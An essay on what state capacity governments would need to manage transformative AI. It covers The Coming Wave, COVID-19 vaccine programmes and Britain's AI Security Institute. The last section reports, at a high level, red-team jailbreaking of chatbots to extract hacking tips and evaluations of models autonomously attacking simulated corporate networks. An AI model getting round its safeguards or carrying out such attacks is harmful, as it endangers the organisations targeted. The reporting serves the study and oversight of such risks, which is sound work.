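# What state capacity would be needed to manage transformative AI

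## The argument for more capable states, and how to test it

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did much to popularise the term in 2016. It is defined by its effects rather than its design, so one extremely capable system could qualify, as could many middling ones that together took over most office work. People still dispute how close such AI is, but many writers on AI governance assume it may be close and argue that only governments could manage it, provided they get much better at governing.

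To manage transformative AI, governments would need more state capacity, which is the ability to decide on a policy and carry it out through skilled staff, information, money and legal authority. A parliament can ban the sale of dangerous AI models, but the ban will do very little if no official can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

### Capacity, size and aims

A state can be capable without being domineering. In a 1984 essay, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. A medieval king could have a courtier beheaded at will without knowing how many subjects he had or what they earned. A modern democratic government needs a court before it can jail anyone,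 yet it collects tax from almost every wage before the worker is paid. State capacity is close to infrastructural power.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama drew a related distinction in his 2013 article "What Is Governance?". He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic, so a dictatorship can govern better than a democracy. Fukuyama wanted to separate the quality of administration from the purposes politicians use it for, partly so that researchers could treat the link between democracy and good administration as an open question. He also warned against judging capacity by results, since a country's death rates and exam scores depend on much besides its civil service. The same warning applies to AI, since a country may go years without a disaster because its regulators are good or because nothing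 dangerous happened.

Capacity also does not require a large government. In *Strength Without Weight*, Mulgan (2026) argues for states that are both lean and strong, and gives governments' resistance to change, particularly in Europe, as one reason people mistrust them. For a narrow technical task such as probing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), fifty people who know how to do it may be more useful to a government than a ministry of five thousand who do not.

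### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and the writer and publisher Michael Bhaskar, makes the best-known popular case for more capable states. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, so he runs one of the businesses that a more capable state would supervise. It is hard to say whether this interest biases him for or against such supervision. The book recommends outside audits and slower development, both of which would cost a company like Microsoft money. But *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay he wrote with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, recommends that technology companies attend international summits on AI and sign the resulting agreements, which would suit Microsoft.

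The book calls the goal containment, meaning the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology. It covers synthetic biology as well as AI, but its argument about states is the same for both and has four premises.

The argument begins with how technologies spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar claim that almost every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and has then proliferated. They expect AI to do so unusually fast, and they call it "omni-use" because one general system can serve medicine, transport and weapons design. *The AI power paradox* reports that three years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with systems less than one-sixtieth of its size. Meta's large language model Llama-1 leaked onto the internet in March 2023, within days of its release. Suleyman and Bremmer expected open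 versions of later models to appear two or three years after the leading laboratories had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the originals.

Historians may object to the general law. In *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), a review of the book, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. For state capacity, though, the law matters less than the lag before copies appear. During those months or years, the most capable models belong to a handful of companies, which depend on a very narrow supply chain. According to a passage from the book reproduced in Goodreads' *The Coming Wave Quotes*, one American firm, Nvidia, designs most of the advanced chips, one Taiwanese firm makes most of them, and one Dutch firm supplies the machinery. A government that acts during the lag has to deal with only these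 few firms, rather than with anyone who can rent a computer. So even if the premise is right, it gives less reason to despair than the book's first chapter title ("Containment Is Not Possible") implies, and more reason to act quickly.

The next premise is that the builders will not restrain themselves. Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that geopolitical competition, enormous financial rewards and an open research culture drive development, and they expect states and companies to race ahead whatever regulators try. In *The AI power paradox*, Suleyman and Bremmer apply this to the United States and China, arguing that each government fears the other's lead more than the technology and so regards a pause as unilateral disarmament. They also call the voluntary safety pledges that seven AI developers made in July 2023 no substitute for binding law, even though one of the seven was Inflection AI, which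 Suleyman then led. The book is less strict about this premise than it sounds, since one of its ten proposed steps asks companies to build a public purpose into the pursuit of profit, which would be pointless if commercial incentives decided everything.

The third premise is that only states have the authority to impose restraint. The book bases this on what it calls the grand bargain, in which citizens grant the state a monopoly on the use of force and expect order and public services in return, including making use of new technologies while limiting the damage. A company can stop its own project, but it cannot inspect a competitor, fine it or shut it down. The eighth chapter, as excerpted in *The Coming Wave(2023)*, a reader's online collection of extracts (esse, 2025), ends by naming the nation-state as the one entity that could "perhaps" provide a solution. The "perhaps" is warranted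 because authority is only one part of state capacity. Suleyman himself, writing with Bremmer, says that governments neither understand nor control AI.

Finally, the states that would have to do this are already weak. According to SuperSummary's study guide *Part 3, Chapters 9-12*, the ninth chapter reports that since 2010 more countries have declined than advanced on measures of democracy, and that trust in government has eroded, especially in the United States. Suleyman also draws on his own time around government. survival8's *The Grand Bargain (Ch9)* (2026), a blogger's summary of the chapter, mentions the chaotic UN climate negotiations in Copenhagen and the inertia of London's city government, and compares them with Facebook's growth to 100 million users within a few years. Suleyman and Bhaskar add that AI will weaken states further through misinformation, lost jobs, new forms of violence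 and catastrophic accidents. If so, a government that delays building capacity could find it harder to do later.

Together, the premises support the conclusion that states need to become more capable, but they do not show that states can. Mitcham and Fuchs press this point in *AI's Wave*. Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* calls for an "Apollo program" on AI safety, and they respond with the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon, which was very hard but well defined, and lifting people out of poverty, where nobody agrees on what the problem is or when it has been solved. They think safe AI on an international scale is a problem of the second kind. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing *The Coming Wave* for Air University Press, finds most of its ten steps unattainable because of bureaucracy and cost, and notes that Suleyman more or less admits it. That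 is fair, but it concerns present capacity, which the book says is too low. One can check whether particular governments have managed to raise it.

Suleyman and Bhaskar also fear the opposite failure, in which a government watches everybody in the name of controlling the technology. China's surveillance system illustrates the danger.

### Is the nation-state the wrong instrument?

A different criticism comes from inside the American military. In *The Coming Wave*, a review for the National Defense University Press, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept that containment is a problem but reject relying on the nation-state to solve it. They argue that AI and synthetic biology will put great power into so many hands that no single state should expect to contain them, so containment has to be international. International cooperation on that scale would require governments to give up some sovereignty,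 which strengthening nation-states would make harder. They add that rivalry between states follows from a political order that people chose and could change. Their alternatives range from an international government to milder arrangements that would still take some power from states.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Suleyman, because he does not think that states can do the job separately. The book's seventh step, which Mitcham and Fuchs quote, calls for a treaty on AI comparable to the nuclear treaties, with limits that cross borders. *The AI power paradox* goes further and says that governance "cannot be exclusively state centered". It proposes three overlapping international regimes: one to establish the facts about AI and advise governments on its risks, one to prevent an arms race, and one to manage the disruption.

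A better reply to the reviewers is that international agreements work through national governments. Governments have to employ the inspectors, license the data centres, pass the implementing law and prosecute companies that cheat, because no world body has the staff or the courts to do this by itself. A state that cannot find out what its own laboratories are building cannot credibly assure another state that they have stopped. Khooshabeh and Underwood come close to granting this when they write that cooperation requires nation-states to evolve until they are "capable of international solutions".

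Part of the objection still holds. A state with more expert staff and quicker decisions is also a stronger competitor, and the book's premises don't guarantee that it will use its new abilities for restraint. The second premise even suggests that it won't, since governments are among the racers. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, that international AI governance has failed because the political economy of AI makes coordination close to impossible, not for lack of foresight. If they are right, hiring better analysts will not produce agreements, and coordination has to count as a separate requirement.

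### Why rules arrive late

Even a well-run government tends to regulate new technology late. Writers on regulation call the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it the pacing problem. Incompetence explains only part of it. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that premature rules can easily be badly framed, too strict in one place and too lax in another. Regulators therefore often wait until they understand more, and accept an early gap. The paper also lists less respectable causes, both in the regulatory process and in the regulating bodies.

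The classic account of the underlying difficulty is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, habits and political interests have grown up around the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, a planner could have designed cities around some form of transport other than cars, but had no grounds for doing so. By 1970 the grounds were clear, but suburbs had already been built around cars.

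Collingridge thought that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer choices they can correct later and try to notice their mistakes quickly. Some recent writers on AI have developed a similar idea called radical optionality, which means building the ability to act before deciding what to do.

AI makes the dilemma sharper because the period between "too early to know" and "too late to change" may be short. *The AI power paradox* notes that the European Union's main laws on data protection and online platforms took a decade or more to appear, and that the United States still had no full equivalent in 2023. SuperSummary's *Part 4, Chapter 13-Afterword* reports that Suleyman considers regulation useful but, for this reason, insufficient. But Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world* describes governments rewriting rules very quickly during COVID-19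 to allow telemedicine and drone delivery. This suggests that some of the usual slowness comes from how governments choose to work, which they can change when they are frightened enough.

### Five tests

survival8 summarises the ninth chapter as calling for competent, agile and trusted states, and saying that containment demands coordination, legitimacy and expertise. Few people would disagree with these terms, but they are nearly useless for judging a real government. The five tests below replace them with things an outsider could look for in expertise, speed, accountability and trust, long-term choice, and coordination between states.

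The sign of expertise is whether a government's own staff can run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things. The sixth of the book's steps, as Mitcham and Fuchs quote it, asks democratic governments to get back to "building real technology" and to nurture "in-house capability". If only the developer can examine a model, the government depends on the company that made it for information about the risk. Advisory panels and consultants' reports do not remove that dependence, and headcount is weak evidence of expertise. Stronger evidence would be public evaluators getting access to a model before its release, choosing their own tests and finding something that the developer had missed or played down.

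Speed is the number of days from when a credible warning reaches officials to when they make an identifiable decision, which may be a reasoned decision to leave things alone. Counting from the invention of the technology would unfairly penalize governments for the sensible waiting that the actuaries describe. A quick decision can be foolish, but in Collingridge's terms it is less worrying if the government can easily reverse it.

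Accountability requires officials to publish their reasons and evidence for what they did. It also requires that a court, legislature or auditor with no stake in the decision can review it and force a correction. Paperwork can be mistaken for accountability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* compares an older American government document on management with a modern one. The older one directed its questions to specific officials and made them look at waste directly, while the modern one calls for new reports and meetings, which show concern without making anybody responsible. The foundation wants a bureaucracy that can take responsibility for a mission and answer for it if the mission fails. Accountability slows decisions, since reasons take time to write and judges take time to read them. Governments can reduce the delay by acting first under a temporary order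 and submitting to review soon afterwards.

Trust matters alongside accountability because people comply more readily with a regulator they trust, and a government needs a lot of trust if it asks people to forgo a useful product. In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how far they trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 55 per cent for people's own country, 53 per cent for the European Union, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. About nine in ten Indians trusted their own country, compared with fewer than a quarter of Greeks. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their country and 47 per cent did not.

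In 2025 few survey respondents anywhere had seen their government regulate an AI model, so many of their answers must reflect feelings about government in general. People can also trust a state more or less than it deserves. The survey is therefore decent evidence of whether the public would accept a regulator, but poor evidence of whether the regulator does its job well. On that question, the regulator's published reasons for its decisions and independent reviews of its work deserve more weight than the survey where they disagree with it.

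Long-term choice is the hardest quality to observe. A government shows it by accepting a sacrifice now for a later benefit, such as spending money on a danger that has not arrived, forgoing tax revenue or growth, or angering an industry before an election. *The AI power paradox* makes precaution its first principle, on the grounds that some harms from AI could be irreversible and that governments should prevent them before they happen. Every government endorses precaution in speeches, so a test has to look at how large the sacrifice is and who bears it. Restricting a foreign company's product takes little sacrifice and may even please domestic firms, whereas restricting a national champion takes much more. This test goes beyond capacity as Fukuyama defines it, because a highly capable government may simply prefer the short term. That would be a failure of aims, which recruitment could not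 fix. Accountability also falls outside his definition, which deliberately omits democracy. Managing transformative AI on Suleyman and Bhaskar's terms therefore takes both capacity and a certain kind of politics.

Evidence that states are coordinating comes from seeing them share information or act jointly, as when one government passes its test results to another, two agencies examine the same model together, or several countries impose the same restriction at the same time. Verification, in which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, is stronger evidence because it requires each side to reveal something it would rather hide. Summit declarations and promises to keep talking are much weaker evidence. They may be necessary first steps, but governments can sign them without sharing new information or changing what any laboratory does.

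## COVID-19: fast vaccines after neglected preparation

COVID-19 is a good first case for these tests because most governments faced the same danger at about the same time in 2020, and auditors later published what some of them had done. The American and British governments helped companies produce vaccines faster than anyone had before. Governments had been much worse at preparing for a pandemic, perhaps partly because voters are more likely to notice the response to a disaster than the preparation for one.

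### Buying vaccines before they existed

A new vaccine usually takes at least ten years, partly because companies work through the stages in order. They test a candidate on animals, then on a few dozen people, then on thousands, and leave most of the manufacturing until late. According to the US Government Accountability Office's audit *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), two vaccine companies said this order limits their losses, since the later stages cost the most and each stage shows whether the next is worth paying for. That is sensible for a company, but in a pandemic the delay harms the public. Both governments therefore took over much of the financial risk so that companies could run several stages at once.

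The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. Officials looked for candidates that had promising early data, could enter large trials between July and November, and could reach 100 million doses by mid-2021. They backed six, which used three technologies, two of which had never been used in a licensed vaccine.

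Backing six vaccine candidates raised the chance that at least one would work. If each had an independent 40 per cent chance of working (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be about 95 per cent. In reality the failures were linked, because all six candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus, and a bad choice of target could have made them all fail. The mix of technologies protected against other failures, such as a side effect or a manufacturing fault specific to one technology.

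The government then promised to buy doses. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) puts the awards for developing, making or buying an initial 600 million doses at $12.8 billion. Officials negotiated terms with each company separately. Pfizer took no development money and agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, which the government would pay for only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna needed money sooner, and received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. In August it received a $1.2 billion contract for 100 million doses, under which the government paid as the company met milestones, even before authorisation. Moderna would also earn a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorised its vaccine by 31 January 2021, and the government could order up to 400 million more doses.

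With this money, companies began large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, even though a failed trial would have left them with unusable doses. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. By December officials had also put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, which obliged suppliers to serve the vaccine makers first. The companies still ran the large trials, and the FDA waited for about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. Both vaccines had shown about 95 per cent efficacy.

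Production lagged behind vaccine development. By the end of January 2021 the two companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. The cost rose from about $13 billion in commitments at the end of 2020 to at least $20 billion by mid-March. A Rappler news report on a later audit put the total above $30 billion.

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, inside the business department, because ministers doubted that the civil service knew enough to secure vaccines quickly. According to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, officials found about 190 vaccines in development, dropped those that could not start human trials that year, and cut the remaining 50 or so to 23. They investigated 12 closely and by November had signed contracts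 for five. Those contracts covered 267 million doses, about four for every resident, at an expected £2.9 billion. The government agreed to pay £914 million of this upfront. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the regulator rejected the vaccine, and two provided for none. In June, officials had estimated the chance of developing a vaccine and deploying it on schedule at between 26 and 77 per cent.

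Ministers also changed how decisions were approved. The Taskforce's chair, appointed in May, reported directly to the Prime Minister. In September the Treasury let the business department spend up to £150 million on a single investment without Treasury approval, up from £70 million. Larger proposals still went to the department's investment committee, but its review now took seven to nine days instead of four weeks, and a new panel of four ministers then decided together. Officials still had to write a full business case each time. The American programme gained similar freedom by putting about two-thirds of its money through agreements exempt from some procurement law.

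The British regulator approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and the health service began using it six days later. According to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022), the UK Health Security Agency estimated that vaccination had prevented up to 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021.

### What emergency money could not buy

Before the pandemic, Britain was planning a Vaccine Manufacturing and Innovation Centre, due to open in summer 2022. In May 2020 the government announced £93 million to expand it and open it a year earlier. By August, officials expected it to be fully operational only in early 2022, two or three months ahead of the original date. If an earlier government had started building the centre two years sooner, it would have been ready.

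Governments also did too little to prepare for distribution. Public Health England, which had long experience of vaccination programmes, complained in June 2020 that the Taskforce's senior boards lacked people with such experience. Such expertise was not regularly represented until September. In the United States, GAO recommended in September 2020 that the health department set a timetable for a national distribution plan. Once doses became available, some states did not know how many they would receive or when, which made it hard for local clinics to book appointments.

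Some preparation had happened, and it was cheap. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop the type of vaccine the company later used against COVID-19. The grant was about 2 per cent of what the government agreed to pay for Moderna's first 100 million doses.

### Why governments prepare too little

The best-known evidence on this comes from American natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county election returns with records of disasters and government spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though it estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

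A president with $100 million to spend on a region that often floods could build levees and drains. At the estimated ratio, they would prevent $1.5 billion of damage. If the president builds nothing and the government sends $100 million in relief after the floods, the president's party gains votes. The relief helps the flooded households, but it only moves part of their loss to taxpayers, so the country is $1.4 billion worse off than it would have been with the levees and drains.

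If voters weighed a dollar of avoided damage equally with a dollar of public spending, they would need to notice only one-fifteenth of the benefit for the levees to gain a president as much support as the spending lost. Healy and Malhotra's result suggests that they notice almost none of it. Voters don't see the floods that levees prevent, and much of the benefit may arrive under a later president from the other party.

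It would be a mistake to apply the ratio to pandemics, let alone AI, because it is an estimate for past American spending on natural disasters, and the cheapest and most useful projects may come first. The incentive is the more important finding, and it makes Operation Warp Speed less surprising, since buying vaccines during a pandemic is closer to relief than to preparedness.

Election results do not prove that voters would oppose preparation if it were explained to them. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research which found that opposition came from misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness over relief or from lack of information, not from inexperience of disasters. This is mildly encouraging, because governments can inform people, but it counts against the common hope that one frightening AI accident would make the public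 demand prevention.

### Preparedness scores and trust

The United States' experience of COVID-19 seems to count against the value of preparation. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by their ability to deal with epidemics, put the United States first and Britain second. By late March 2021 the United States had reported more than 545,000 deaths from COVID-19.

One bad result for the top-ranked country could be chance, so a broader comparison is more useful. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2022) used estimates of infections and deaths in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. It adjusted these estimates for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as population age, population density, altitude and national income, then compared them with 12 preparedness indices, seven measures of health-care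 capacity, and ten other social and political conditions.

The preparedness indices had no meaningful relationship with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Countries had fewer infections where people trusted the government more, where they trusted one another more, and where the government was less corrupt. In middle-income and rich countries, where vaccines were easier to get, higher trust also went with higher vaccination rates. Bollyky and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, assuming that trust was the cause. Global infections would have been 12.9 per cent lower (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8) with that level of trust in government, and 40.3 per cent lower (24.3 to 51.4) with that level of trust between people.

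That supposition is a large one because nobody can assign trust to countries at random, and trusting societies may differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed. The researchers also tested nearly thirty factors, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The case is stronger because both kinds of trust and low corruption were associated with infection rates in the same direction, but most of the variation in those rates remained unexplained. Denmark is also a demanding standard, since about three-quarters of countries would have to become more trusting to match it.

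The apparent failure of the preparedness indices may partly reflect differences in reporting. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries recorded their infections and deaths more fully, so raw counts make them look worse than they were. Bollyky and colleagues used models to correct for under-reporting, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this bias. Even so, a country can score highly for having laboratories and emergency plans, and its leaders may still ignore the plans. For the same reason, I would give little weight to "AI readiness" rankings that count strategies and new agencies.

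National averages also hide gaps in trust or access within a country. By the end of October 2021, 86 per cent of White British adults in England had received two doses, compared with 48 per cent of adults of Chinese origin.

Public trust would probably matter in a different way for AI than it did for COVID-19. Pandemic policy needed millions of people to stay at home and get vaccinated, whereas limits on frontier models would need compliance from a few companies. Public trust would matter mostly for keeping those limits in place.

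### Buying a product and restraining one

Managing AI differs in important ways from developing vaccines, though the vaccine programmes make some people optimistic about what governments could do about AI. Everyone involved in the programmes agreed on what a vaccine should do, and a trial could show whether it worked. In the terms that Mitcham and Fuchs borrowed from Richard Nelson, developing one was closer to a moon landing than to ending poverty. A trial of a few months can show that a vaccine is 95 per cent effective, but no trial that short can yet show that an AI model is safe.

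The companies also wanted to do what the governments asked. They received guaranteed sales and kept most of their intellectual property. In four of the five British contracts, the government promised to cover certain legal claims over side effects without limit. An AI company that delays or withdraws a model loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors, so a government that wants restraint has to compel or compensate it.

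The American government's access to vaccine companies depended heavily on its money. The five companies that took development funding let officials into their factories and agreed to let another manufacturer make their vaccine for the government if they abandoned it. Pfizer, which took no such funding, accepted neither condition. This did little harm because Pfizer was as eager as the government to get the vaccine delivered. If a company's interests had conflicted with the government's, officials would have badly needed the access they lacked with Pfizer.

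A smaller episode is a better guide to how a government can restrain companies. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reported American cases of a rare and severe type of blood clot. They lifted the pause ten days later. The FDA could act without Janssen's goodwill because companies needed its permission to sell a vaccine, it could revoke an authorisation, and its staff could judge the evidence for themselves. Legislators had created those powers long before COVID-19.

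### How the two governments did on the tests

The best result was speed. The US health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, his department made its first vaccine awards in March, and Operation Warp Speed followed 105 days after the declaration. That was slow compared with the spread of the virus, but very fast for a programme of this size.

Both governments also found the expertise they needed, largely by borrowing staff, but they had trouble keeping it. About two-fifths of the British Taskforce's staff came from outside the civil service. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that when the American partnership dissolved at the end of 2021, the health department had no strategy for filling gaps in its workforce. The department disagreed with GAO's recommendation to develop one. Britain closed its Taskforce in September 2022, according to *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*,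 although one of its original goals was to help build a permanent vaccine capability.

Accountability was mixed. The National Audit Office published its first investigation only eight days after the first vaccination. It reported that 38 people in the Taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest, and that officials had used no common scoring system, which made it harder to compare how they chose each vaccine. The chair reported to the Prime Minister, not to either of the responsible departments. Auditors in both countries could expose such problems but could not force anyone to fix them. The *Lancet* study suggests that trust helped, but it doesn't show how a government could build more of it in time.

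Neither government did well on long-term choice, since most of the money came after people had started dying. International coordination was weak too. Britain negotiated priority access in four of its five contracts, and American officials sought large-scale manufacturing at home. Britain contributed up to £548 million to help poorer countries get vaccines through COVAX, an international purchasing scheme. But COVAX promised participating countries enough to vaccinate at most a fifth of their people, while Britain had ordered enough to vaccinate its whole population twice over. Rich countries mostly competed for supplies in this crisis, although some writers argue that crises can produce international agreements.

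## Britain's AI Security Institute: expert staff without legal powers

In 2023 the British government tried to repeat the success of its Vaccine Taskforce in AI. In April it announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million, and in June it put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The Vaccine Taskforce closed after less than two and a half years, but AISI has kept growing. Few organisations outside the AI companies can test frontier models as well as it can. But its staff have no legal right to see a model and no power to stop a company from releasing one.

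### Hiring experts into the civil service

According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. Ministers therefore hired researchers rather than inspectors. By May 2024 the institute had over 30 technical researchers, according to *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the trade association techUK. The institute's new chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had come from OpenAI. Now called the AI Security Institute, it claims on its website to have over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a structure that lets it "operate like a startup".

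In 2025, AISI advertised jobs with an ordinary civil service salary plus a technical allowance, which could bring a senior researcher's total pay to about £145,000. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI still pays less than the private sector. The work probably makes up for some of the difference, since few people outside AI companies get to examine unreleased models. If the companies stopped sharing their models, AISI might lose staff as well as information.

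The 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT gets £1.2bn boost to fund cross-department digital priorities*. It also funded a twentyfold expansion of Britain's public computing resource for AI research, to which the government had promised the institute priority access. In October 2026 the Chancellor announced a further £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Neither sum is annual, and a columnist in Mint's *The UK has already built the watchdog* put the yearly budget at about £66 million. The American testing centre gets about an eighth as much, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

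The 2025 name change altered the institute's emphasis more than its work. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced it at the Munich Security Conference. According to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from his department (DSIT), AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute had covered security from the start, and in his speech Kyle still listed the loss of human control over AI among the subjects its scientists were studying. The change most clearly hurt people worried about discrimination by AI systems, who now had to rely on ordinary regulators. Many of those regulators lack technical expertise, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

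### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's evaluators test what a model can do and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. A "red team" tests the safeguards by acting as an attacker. In spring 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a report that first appeared in the New York Times. The institute has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, but the defences are improving. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

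The institute's evaluators have had to keep making their capability tests harder. None of the five models in their first public results, in May 2024, could carry out long tasks without human help, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Less than two years later, the evaluators were testing whether a model could take over an entire simulated company network.

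The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

The evaluators began with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver retrieves hidden text to prove it has broken into a system. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Just over a year earlier, no model had solved any of them.

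A puzzle of this kind is a poor guide to a real attack, in which an intruder has to complete many steps in order and can get stuck at any of them. The institute had built a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", which it estimated would take human professionals about 20 hours. According to AISI's results in BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

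In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

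Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. If both versions were equally able, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The stronger finding is that models had begun to finish an attack that none had finished before April. But the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the test assumed that the attacker already had access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself in those conditions, but did not claim that it could successfully attack well-defended ones.

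The institute uses results like these to estimate how fast the danger is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over two years, the tasks would become eight times longer at the November rate and about 34 times longer at the February rate. A cyber-defence plan based on the November estimate would have needed rewriting within three months.

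AISI has also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. In its cyber tests, recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Suleyman and Bremmer had expected open versions of leading models to arrive two or three years after the originals. For cyber-attacks at least, a government may have less than a year in which it can control a dangerous ability by dealing with a handful of companies, and Parliament often takes longer than that to pass a law.

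### Access by invitation

The institute gets models before release through voluntary agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. When its evaluators find a weakness, they tell the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. They can also brief ministers, work with the intelligence agencies or publish their findings. They cannot order a company to fix the weakness, postpone a release or hand over its next model.

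Voluntary cooperation works well for fixing faulty safeguards, because the company gets free expert security research and wants to avoid embarrassment. It is less likely to work when the sensible remedy is a six-month delay that would let a competitor get ahead.

In September 2026 AISI's access failed for a different reason. Early that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader raised it at Prime Minister's Questions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Anthropic said the model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was available only to some American organisations. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary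 committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He said his staff had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The British government said this followed work with the developers and the US government. Officials had evidently been able to negotiate, but their access now depended on a foreign government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

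A British law might not have prevented this. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers. A legal power would be more useful for models sold or being developed in Britain, including at Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

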